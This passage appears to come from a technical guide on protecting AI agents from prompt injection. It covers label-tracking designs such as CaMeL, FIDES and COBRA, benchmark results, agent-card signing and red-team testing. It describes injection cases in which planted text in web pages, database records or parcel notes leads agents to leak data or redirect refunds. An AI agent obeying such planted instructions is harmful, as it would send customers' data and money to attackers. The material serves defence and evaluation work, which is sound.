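| Fetch the case | The message comes from the customer, and the email address from the shop's account records. The shop and this customer may read both. | Staff may always open cases, so the policy allows it |
| Fetch the warranty page | The text comes from the web, and anyone may read it | The site is on the shop's list, so the policy allows it |
| Have the quarantined model draft an answer | The draft depends on the customer's message and the web page. The shop and this customer may read it. | None, because the quarantined model has no tools |
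| Email the draft | None | The address must come from account records, and its owner must be allowed to read the draft |

The privileged model receives only the staff member's request and the tool descriptions. If the warranty page contains an instruction to send the customer's details elsewhere, the quarantined model may repeat it in the draft, but the program has no step that would carry it out.

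Suppose the message in the case came from an impostor who asks for the reply to be sent to a new address. If the program took the address from the message, the label would show that an outsider supplied it. The policy would then block the email or require a staff member to approve it, whereas a system using only the dual-model pattern would send it.

The labels don't show whether the warranty page is accurate. If an attacker has changed the page to say that the warranty excludes seals, the system will still send its reply to the right address, but the answer will be wrong.

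When a customer's message has to start the work, the shop can have the quarantined model sort it into one of a few categories, such as delivery, repair or refund, and then run the matching fixed program. CaMeL is more useful for varied requests from people the shop trusts, such as its staff.

### Hiding less in FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program without seeing any results. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time and see the results that are safe to show it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the system combines two values, x and y, it also combines their labels:

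readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns a result, the software shows the planner only the fields that are at least as trusted as the conversation so far, and replaces the others with variable names. In a bank statement, for instance, the planner might see the dates and amounts but not the payment descriptions, which the payers wrote. The planner can pass a hidden field to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted field makes the whole conversation untrusted from then on.

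Before a tool runs, the software can enforce two rules. Untrusted text must not have influenced any action with consequences, and everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it. An owner can relax the first rule for particular inputs. For example, the owner might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted conversation but allow the body to contain text from the web.

FIDES can also limit how much information passes from a quarantined model to the planner. Suppose a user wants the assistant to create a calendar entry if anyone has recently emailed to ask for a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and the planner uses that answer to decide whether to create the entry. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among four actions carries at most two. An attacker may still be able to pick the answer, but can't fit a new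 instruction into it. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their main tests because few of the tasks needed it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these designs have been tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. It has 97 user tasks. The first version paired each task with every attacker goal for the same software, which made 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the outcome, because an attack that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attacker succeeds.

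In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Costa and colleagues later ran several designs on GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages across the four kinds of software.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
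|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% | 72% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% | 39% |
| All tool results hidden, with label checks | 0 | 46% | 45% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% | 52% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The checks did more for security than the hidden variables. Without the checks, nothing stopped the FIDES planner from opening hostile text and acting on it. But adding them to an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, because almost anything it read from outside blocked its later actions. FIDES recovered some of that loss, completing 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, which was better at using the variables.

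FIDES did not help on travel tasks, where it completed 41% and the ordinary agent with checks completed 73%. The rules allowed many travel tools to run after untrusted text, so the variables only made the work harder. A simpler defence, in which the model picks the tools it needs at the start and software disables the rest, let 20 attacks through because an attacker can still misuse a tool that the task needs.

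The zeros in the table also cover fewer kinds of attack than they seem to. Costa and colleagues removed cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that changed the wording of a result without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. A false warranty answer would fall into that group.

Newer models resist these attacks much better, even when nothing separates outside text from control decisions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo to systems with several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and 0% on GPT-5.5. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the average across all five models from 12.9% to 0.2%.

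CaMeL had a clearer effect on task completion, which it lowered by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separation may still be worthwhile with a strong model. The attacks in the tests were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which people found successful attacks on every leading model tested. Separation is more valuable where a single successful attack would do great damage, because its protection does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

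### Crossing from one agent to another

Protecting every agent separately does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of some job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A hostile record in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

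The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary inside the instruction it wrote for the notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request and planned an extra email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent had labelled untrusted became trusted when it reached the next. Boundary laundering explained every successful attack against the separately protected agents.

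The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and one for values from tools, which that model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each value keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. None of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the five models. The extra restriction lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

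Multi-CaMeL comes closest of these designs to the separate channels of a network, but it covers only systems in which each agent receives instructions from a single parent. Agents that message one another freely or share a memory would need the same protection at every point where text passes between them, including labels that stay attached when a system rewrites a saved record.

Some owners want the orchestrator to keep choosing the next agent during the task, within limits. ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets those limits before the task begins. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a language model first draws a graph of permitted calls between agents and writes rules for each link. During the task, ordinary software checks that each call is in the graph, and a model then judges whether it follows that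 link's rules. The shop's graph for repair questions could connect the orchestrator to the web-reading agent and the reply writer, with no path to the code-running agent.

A more common defence, often called an alignment check, uses a model to decide whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. Jha and colleagues considered this insufficient. A harmful action can appear to serve the goal, as running a suggested repair did in the hijacking attacks of 2025, and the checking model has to rely on text that may include the attacker's version of events. That text doesn't affect the graph, because the system drew the graph earlier.

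ControlValve's second stage still uses a model as judge, so only the graph gives firm protection. The model that creates the graph can also make it too permissive, which leaves a gap for the whole task.

### When content has to choose the next step

Users sometimes want outside text to direct the work, as when they say "Do what this email asks." This gives the email's writer partial control, and no label can show which of the email's requests the user would have approved. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by hand, and their percentages imply that 20 of the 97 depend on content in this way. Nearly all are banking or Slack tasks, such as reading a file and following the instructions in it. FIDES usually blocks these by design, because a conversation that contains the file can't make a payment. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions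 from third parties, so it should be a harder test for separated systems.

Letting outside text trigger only a fixed set of actions is a reasonable compromise. The kitchen shop could let a supplier's email trigger one of three actions: changing a delivery date, confirming a shipment or forwarding an invoice to the accounts department. A hostile email could trigger the wrong action, but it couldn't add a new one to the set.

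The privileged model can also write branches into the program in advance for different situations. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need many branches, because nobody can predict every pop-up or failed click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan for such agents, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

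An attacker can exploit any branch in the program by supplying false information that sends it down an approved but harmful path. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that this succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with the dual-model pattern. Planning in advance gave almost no protection because the dual-model agent was still following its plan when it took the harmful path.

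Their own system, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform there and what values it may send. It sets these limits before the agent reads anything, and software outside the model checks every web request and tool call against them. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the researchers' benchmark and kept 97% of the dual-model agent's success on ordinary tasks. The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when an action breaks the limits for its branch, which is exactly what COBRA checks.

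Tests on other researchers' benchmarks are more informative. All 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded when COBRA could limit only which sites the agent contacted, but COBRA blocked them all when it had an approved list of each site's operations. Few websites publish such lists, and someone has to review and update any list made by outsiders. COBRA also performed poorly in situations its plan did not cover. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51% as an ordinary agent and 39% with COBRA.

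Fixed plans can cause mistakes even without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a different machine or date when the requested data was missing. The parent agent's program was already written, so it sometimes used the wrong data without detecting the error.

### False data inside a sound plan

A plan can follow every rule and still rely on false information. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of a checkout request that contains only item numbers. COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or customer review may display a false one, and it can't check that price against the request. As with saved notes, the shop should take important facts from its own records or the manufacturer's authenticated service.

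Hiding data can also make a decision worse. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the payment descriptions, and the planner judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, then changed the password without reading the description. The benchmark counted this as a success and the agent broke no rules, but it had ignored the most relevant evidence.

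A guarantee based on labels holds only if the software tracks them correctly, and the labels can be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found flaws in how CaMeL tracks labels, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits one of them. Suppose a program sets a value to "not covered" and changes it to "covered" only if the warranty page lists the fault. If the page doesn't list it, the value may keep its trusted label, even though the page determined the outcome. The policy would then treat a value that an attacker could control as trusted.

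### Asking a person

When a policy can't settle whether an action is safe, the system can ask the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would soon learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He based this on argument rather than measurement, but the CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue among the system's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

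Staff will probably stop reading the emails if the shop sends 500 a day and they must approve each one. If the policy automatically allows replies to addresses in the account records and 1% of emails go elsewhere, staff have five to review. Each approval request should show the new address and where it came from. For a change of address, staff could call the customer on the number already on file, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking a button.

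### Model routers

A model router is the hardest component to separate from outside text because it judges difficulty from the same customer query that a model must answer. If the controller hid the query behind a variable name, the router would have nothing to score. Most of the patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe do not protect against hostile text in the user's own request, which is where rerouting attacks usually place it.

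Rerouting is a form of branch steering. The owner has approved both models in advance, and the attacker's text only determines which one is used. Separation can't prevent this, but the owner can limit each branch beforehand, as COBRA does, here by capping spending on the strong model and giving the cheap one equally good safeguards.

A system can sometimes choose a model without looking at the query. In the warranty example, the privileged model's program could specify the model for each step before the system fetches the page, so nothing on the page could change which model reads it. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one, because extracting facts is easier than planning. It could run on the user's computer, which would keep private text away from the company that provides the planner. But cheap models were the ones that failed to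 report signs of forgery when strong models delegated reading to them, so the shop should not use them for documents that decide a refund.

### Whether prompt injection can be removed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns buyers about any product that claims to stop it. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He recommends safeguards that limit a system's actions without relying on a model, and cites CaMeL and the design patterns as examples.

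The people who build separated systems had mostly answered this point before he made it in December 2025. The CaMeL paper says prompt injection is still not solved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They suggest asking which useful agents can be safe if designers restrict what the agents can do.

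These positions are compatible, since both sides expect attackers to keep fooling models. The builders add that a designer can still rule out particular harms, such as an email going to an address that isn't in the account records. Willison explains that this matters because a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails, as attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that takes the idea further: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule would suit the shop's assistant, because customers need only to see their own orders and ask for refunds. After reading a public web page, the assistant could do only what a stranger could. The rule would limit a personal assistant far more, because its user wants it to act on other people's emails. According to The Record, the rule's author accepted that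 it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

Fixed rules also miss harms that depend on context. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) observe that such rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, a medical detail that is appropriate to share in a health app may be inappropriate in a restaurant booking. They propose placing software beside each agent to check who is sending what to whom and for which task, using central policies that the agent can't change. Unclear cases go to a further check that interprets the context. If a language model does the interpreting, outside text could again influence control decisions. They have not yet tested the design.

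The evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and COBRA comes from benchmarks, so it can't show how well they would work with a business's real customers and staff. Network operators have adopted a similar division in their own use of language models. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes recent systems and industry prototypes in which the models interpret operators' requests, gather evidence and draft network changes. Separate controllers, with their own verification and authorisation, decide whether to carry out those changes.

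## Proving who sent a message or published a tool

Several of the rules suggested for the kitchen shop depend on it knowing who it is dealing with. One example is the rule that it accept news of parcel delays only from the courier's authenticated service. This is easy to follow when a programmer has put the courier's web address in the shop's code, but harder when an orchestrator finds other companies' agents and chooses which to call itself.

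### Agent cards

Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. More than 150 organisations now back it, and the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to apps, and the large cloud companies support it.

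A company that offers an agent publishes an agent card, a short file at a standard address on its website. The card describes the agent's skills in ordinary language and lists the address for requests and the accepted login methods. An orchestrator can read the card and decide to use the agent without human review.

Whoever controls the card can therefore influence which agent gets a task and where it is sent. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, someone who alters or replaces a card can redirect requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes a version of this attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

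A signature on a card shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly that text, as would a signature on a tool's description. A signature on a message shows which key holder sent it and that nobody has altered it. To prevent reuse, the signed part should also name the recipient and include a date or session number.

### Checking one card

Suppose the courier offers an agent that handles claims for lost parcels, and the shop's software has just downloaded its card. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the check:

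1. The software reads the signature's header, which names the signing method and the key, and may give a web address for the key.
2. It gets the public key from that address or from its own store of trusted keys.
3. It removes the signature and certain default values from the card, then puts the rest into a standard form, as sign-c does with model replies.
4. It checks the signature against the header and the card together:

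signed text = encode(header) + "." + encode(card in standard form)

If someone has changed the address for requests, the signed text is different and the check fails.

The result is only as trustworthy as the key from step 2. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with their own key and include a web address for that key, and every calculation will succeed. The shop has to know beforehand which key belongs to the courier, or at least accept keys only from the courier's own domain. Ghumare explains that signing protects the card's integrity, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

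When the shop downloads a card directly from the courier's website, TLS already shows that the card came from that domain. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a catalogue, or when an intruder controls the website but not the signing key.

The header doesn't have to include a date, so a card that the courier signed last year, listing an address it has since given up, could still pass verification if the key remained valid. DNSSEC signatures, by contrast, carry an expiry date.

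Most of this protection is optional. Companies may sign their cards, and the A2A specification recommends but doesn't require that clients check at least one signature before trusting a card. Developers who use AG2 have to turn on signing and checking separately. The specification forbids the use of revoked keys, but its signing rules don't explain how a client learns that a company has revoked one. The signature covers only the card. For later messages, A2A relies on TLS and credentials that the client sends with each request.

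Few companies publish cards. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 cards, or about one per 116,000. The search could not count agents on private networks, so it understates how much companies use A2A. Even a count of signed cards would not measure how much protection they provide, because a signature helps only if others check it, as with RPKI.

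A correctly signed card can contain instructions aimed at the orchestrator or false claims about an agent's skills, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had language models judge the text. The best judge caught 97.0% of the attacks that the researchers had inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. But on a broader set of artificial cards, the nine models they tested caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks. Attackers can also target the judge through the text it reads, as one of the study's ten kinds of attack does.

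### Authorisation and registries for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A tool's publisher runs an MCP server, which supplies the tool's description and carries out the agent's calls.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol did not require authentication, because developers mostly ran servers on their own computers. In March 2025, a new version required servers that authenticate clients over the web to use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account through a token instead of a password. Since June 2025, clients have had to state which server a token is for, and servers must check that they are the intended recipient. According to the change log (Model Context Protocol, 2025), this rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Without it, a hostile server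 could take a token that the shop's agent had presented and try it on another service.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol changed how clients identify themselves. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, a client could register with a server automatically under any name it chose. The preferred method now uses a document at a web address that the client's developer controls, but the older method remains as a fallback. Model Context Protocol lists further tightening of authorisation among the changes in the 28 July 2026 version.

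These rules mainly help the server decide whether a client may use an account. The shop also needs to know whether the server's tools match their descriptions. A login does not show that, and TLS confirms the server's domain name but not what its tools do. To detect changes, the shop could save a fingerprint of each tool description when staff approve it and have software check the current description against that fingerprint before every use.

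A registry can tie a tool's name to its publisher. When MCP's official registry opened as a preview in September 2025, publishers had to prove that they controlled a GitHub account or a domain before listing a server under the matching name. An attacker could not list a tool under a domain they didn't control, but could still list a harmful one under another name.

Many public servers do not use the protocol's protections. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers through security search engines. About 41% offered their tools without any authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed keys or tokens. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one that a company had intended for internal use let anyone access more than 5,000 records from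 the company's customer database, including names and addresses.

The researchers tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample is not typical of all OAuth servers, because it came from the group that advertised automatic registration and excluded 316 others whose strict company access controls prevented testing. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best-protected servers, but they show that a server can follow the required login method and still implement it badly.

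### A name service for agents

Neither protocol provides a general directory of agents. A2A clients can look at a known website or search a catalogue, but Ghumare notes that there is no standard registry. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is one proposal to fill the gap. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) modelled the original version on DNS. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an April draft, replaced much of that design. The draft was due to expire on 15 October unless renewed.

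Under the second version, the courier would register its claims agent under a name that combines a version number with a domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.claims.courier.example. A registration authority uses the same automated protocol as Let's Encrypt to check that the courier controls the domain. It then issues a certificate for that version and records the registration in a public log designed to reveal any later alteration. The courier adds DNS records that point to the log entry.

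A client can check the registration at three levels:

| Level | What the client checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The agent's ordinary TLS certificate |
| Silver | The same certificate, and a matching fingerprint in DNS records protected by DNSSEC |
| Gold | Everything above, and the entry in the public log |

The level describes what the client checked and doesn't measure how good the agent is. The Silver and Gold levels require DNSSEC, which few .com names use. The registration authority warns an owner whose domain lacks DNSSEC but still accepts the registration.

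Courtney and colleagues introduce the proposal with the example of a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's agent and can't tell the supplier from an impostor with a similar domain name. The minimum registration doesn't solve this, because the impostor controls the similar domain and could register it correctly. An owner can optionally add a legal entity identifier, a number that identifies a company. Even then, the payment agent would need to know which company it meant to pay.

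The registration also shows only which version the owner declared. If the courier changes its agent without registering a new version, the old certificate still works. Proving what is running would require something like the attestation AEGIS uses for gateways, and the draft leaves that to future work.

A hijacker could also pass the domain check, as the Softaculous attackers passed the Let's Encrypt check, and register an agent under the courier's name. The log would give the courier a chance to notice. But the draft requires the authority to revoke the earlier registration when a different operator registers the same domain. As written, this rule could cancel the courier's genuine registration during the attack.

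### How the proposals compare with network defences

| Proposal | Nearest network defence | Similarity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A card | RPKI | A key holder approves the address where others can reach the agent | No registry certifies whose key it is, and the card's claims may be false |
| ANS | DNSSEC, with some of RPKI's role | Clients can check a directory's answer and who may use a name | Similar names, undeclared changes and the agent's behaviour |
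| MCP authorisation | No close match among the three | None, because it controls access to an account | Whether the tool and its description are honest |
| MCP registry | RPKI, in part | It ties a published name to an account or domain | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Signed record of every agent that handled a task | BGPsec | Each participant signs what it passes on | Whether anyone along the way relayed hostile content |

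Card signatures and ANS don't provide the capability in the last row. If the courier's agent passes a claim to an insurer's agent, the shop can authenticate the courier but has no proof of what the insurer wrote. *A2A Trust* (2026), an internet draft from September, defines common formats for permissions between organisations and for audit log entries, which could supply part of a record of what each company wrote. As with BGPsec, a full record would need every company in the chain to take part.

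### An honest sender with a hostile message

Suppose the shop asks the courier's agent whether a lost blender qualifies for compensation. The courier is honest, and its agent has a signed card, a registered name and a valid certificate. To answer, the agent reads the parcel's history, which includes a note in which the blender's intended recipient has planted an instruction. The agent follows the instruction. It replies that the courier accepts the claim and asks the shop to send the refund to a new account, and the courier's software signs this reply as it does every other.

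The shop's software checks the signature, key, certificate and log entry. They all pass because the courier's agent did send the message and nobody altered it, but an outsider determined what the message asked for. A longer key or a more secure log would not help, because the checks worked correctly.

The courier could try to avoid signing hostile messages, but its agent would have to recognise them, which it has just failed to do. The courier could more easily attach a signed label stating that the reply drew on a customer's note. Multi-CaMeL already passes such labels between agents, but when the agents belong to different companies, the shop would have to rely on the courier's software to apply the labels correctly. A label can help a model even if no rule enforces it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) found that marking content as untrusted clearly improved models' recognition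 of malicious content.

The shop therefore has to limit what a genuine message from the courier can do. The shop can accept the courier's word on whether it lost a parcel, but the courier has no authority over where the customer's refund goes. The payment tool already limits refunds to the original payment method.

### What signatures still achieve

A signature doesn't make a message safe, but it is usually worth the work when the shop gives the sender some authority. Authentication stops an attacker from simply posing as the courier and writing whatever they like. They have to steal the courier's key or get the courier's real agent to read and repeat the hostile text. Authentication also lets the shop enforce limits on what the courier may decide, because it can't apply those limits without knowing who the courier is.

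Signatures also help narrow down who is responsible. If a message signed by the courier asks for an improper refund, the shop can send it to the courier, whose staff can look up what their agent had read. The fault may lie with a customer's note or another company's agent, but the shop knows which company to ask first. TLS protects a message in transit but leaves no proof that the shop could later show to someone else. To have such proof when using A2A, two companies would have to sign their messages as well as their agent cards, and keep the signed messages.

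The shop can also stop accepting messages from a sender whose agent has been misled, without cutting off its other partners. If the courier's key has leaked, the courier can revoke it for everyone. Courtney and colleagues aim for revocations to appear within five minutes in the service that clients check. But revocation does little against someone who can cheaply register another domain and start again, so it works better with a list of approved partners than with a policy of trusting any registered agent until it misbehaves.

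### Keys and the root of trust

An agent should never have access to its own signing key. If the courier's agent can run code or read files, hostile text could lead it to reveal the key, and the attacker could then sign messages without the agent. Separate software should hold the key and sign only messages of the expected kind. That software can't detect a hostile reply, but it can reject a request from the lost-parcels agent to sign a new agent card. Because the courier rarely changes the card, it can keep the card's key offline and use a different key for everyday messages.

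Keys also need replacing, and some clients may still need the old key after others have switched to the new one. A2A allows several signatures on a card for this reason. ANS adds work because every change to an agent's software requires a new version and a new certificate. Courtney and colleagues propose a software kit that reduces the process to one command, but they recognise that a compromised kit could steal private keys, much as the poisoned LiteLLM releases stole credentials.

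Someone also has to run the system that certifies the keys. RPKI could build on the existing address registries. ANS can rely on the domain name system for ownership of names, but it needs new registration authorities and private certificate authorities. *Building trust at internet scale* describes a proof of concept of the registry and registration authority built by GoDaddy, a domain seller that employs the first author of the ANS draft. The draft leaves fees, disputes and control of the root certificates to a later paper.

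If one company runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder there could forge both a registration and the log entry meant to expose it. Courtney and colleagues suggest publishing a fingerprint of the log on an independent public ledger. This would reveal later changes to existing entries, but not whether an entry was false when it was added. They also want several competing authorities, which would reduce dependence on one company, although a client that accepts all of them would be only as safe as the least careful one.

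### When only some agents sign

An attacker who can alter a card can just as easily remove its signature, so checking signatures gives little protection if the shop also accepts unsigned cards from everyone. BGPsec has the same problem, and ANS has a similar one. If the public log is unavailable, the ANS client falls back to the DNS and certificate checks and records the fallback, so an attacker who can block the log could remove the strongest check.

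A "verified" mark can also make people or models trust an agent's advice too much. Mao and colleagues found that verified labels increased final harm. Their labels named models, not companies, so the result may not apply to signed cards, but it is still a good reason to keep such marks out of the orchestrator's input and let ordinary software use them.

The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty because it deals with only a few other companies. It can get the courier's and manufacturer's keys when it signs contracts with them, store those keys, and reject any unsigned or wrongly signed card that uses their names. An agent the shop finds in a public directory should have no more authority than an unknown website, even if its registration passes every check.

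## Testing the protections and watching the system in use

Software can check a signed agent card and return a definite yes or no, but no such check exists for whether the kitchen shop's router, memory and orchestrator will withstand a customer seeking an undeserved refund. So the shop has to attack its own system before an outsider does, and keep watching it once customers are using it.

### What to measure for each decision

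The shop needs to measure how often an attack changes a decision separately from how much harm follows, because MemoryDojo found a gap between saving a false record and acting on it. The shop also needs to run ordinary work with each protection switched on, because a refund tool that refuses everyone would stop attacks but be no use to customers.

| Control decision | Share of decisions changed | Harm that followed | Ordinary work lost and false alarms |
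|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | Messages that reach a different model when attacked | Extra spending, worse answers, harmful answers | Difficult but honest questions blocked or sent to the cheap model |
| What to save in memory | False notes saved | Later sessions that act on them | Useful notes rejected |
| Which notes to recall | Later questions that retrieve a false note | Wrong terms or private details in replies | True notes withheld |
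| Which agent acts next | Tasks with a different sequence of agents | Tool calls nobody authorised | Repair questions left unanswered |
| Which page the web-reading agent opens | Requests to sites outside the permitted list | Customer data sent to those sites | Genuine manuals out of reach |
| What code runs | Forbidden programs or tool calls that run | Files and orders exposed | Legitimate staff jobs blocked |
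| Whether a refund is due | Refusals that become approvals | Money paid without grounds | Honest refunds refused or delayed |
| Which provider receives the request | Requests that go to a different company | Private messages disclosed | Failed switches during an outage |

Protections also add cost and delay. The shop should record the slowest replies as well as the average, since a check that calls a second model only for doubtful messages barely changes the average but may keep some customers waiting.

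Each test needs a comparison without the attack, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Han recorded agents that refused a hostile request in one run and agreed to it in another, although the model received the same text both times. Suppose two clean runs of a task call different agents 6% of the time, while a clean run and an attacked run differ 9% of the time. The attack probably accounts for only about three of those nine percentage points.

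An average over several attacks can hide the worst one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks and succeeded 57% of the time overall. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, running a hostile script was dangerous and often worked, while stealing a large amount of data rarely worked but would do great damage. The shop should therefore report each kind of harm separately.

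### Wrong decisions behind normal answers

A customer sees the reply but not the decisions that led to it. Zhang and colleagues point out that users can hardly tell when a router has picked a worse model. If an attack moves questions to the expensive model, the answers may even improve, and the first sign of the attack is a higher bill.

Attackers can also hide harmful actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

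Tests must therefore check which model answered, which tools ran and what changed in the database. To check quality, the shop can send a random 1% of the cheap model's questions to the strong model as well and have staff compare the answers. At the prices in the earlier budget example, 800 extra answers a month would cost $16.

### Why known attacks give false comfort

Researchers tested most published defences against a fixed set of existing attacks, not against an attacker who adapts to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the 12 had reported almost no successful attacks.

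CAISI saw a similar jump with a single model. The best existing attack succeeded against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, and a new attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones resist much better. But they still look safer than they are if the tester stops after one attempt.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The attacking model read each reply before trying again, while the defending model started afresh each time, as it would if a customer kept opening new chats. First attempts succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and were still rising when the tests stopped.

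Attackers gained more from learning from earlier attempts than from simply trying again. In a smaller test, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none, with the same limit of 15 attempts. The defending models had no real tools in these tests, so the results show what a model agrees to do, not what a protected system would let it do.

A collection of old attacks also becomes less useful when the shop changes models. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against models other than the original targets, and only 12% worked. CAISI found in the competition data that attacks that succeeded against more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. If the shop can develop new attacks against only one of its models, it should choose the most resistant and try those attacks on the others.

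The designs that keep outside text away from control decisions have had little of this kind of testing. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems comes mostly from benchmarks with fixed attacks, such as AgentDojo. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against set rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%.

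That test was small, with one weak model and one hand-written attack. Still, such defences should last longer than filters, because new wording can get a message past a filter but can't change a rule that limits refunds to the original payment method.

### Which layer stopped the attack

An attack may fail because the model refused, or because the model obeyed and the software around it blocked the action. In an October 2026 study, Han distinguished these cases by recording everything that passed between an agent and its model. Han sorted 900 attacks by outcome. In each attack, another agent sent the target a task designed to make it run a hostile program.

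| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
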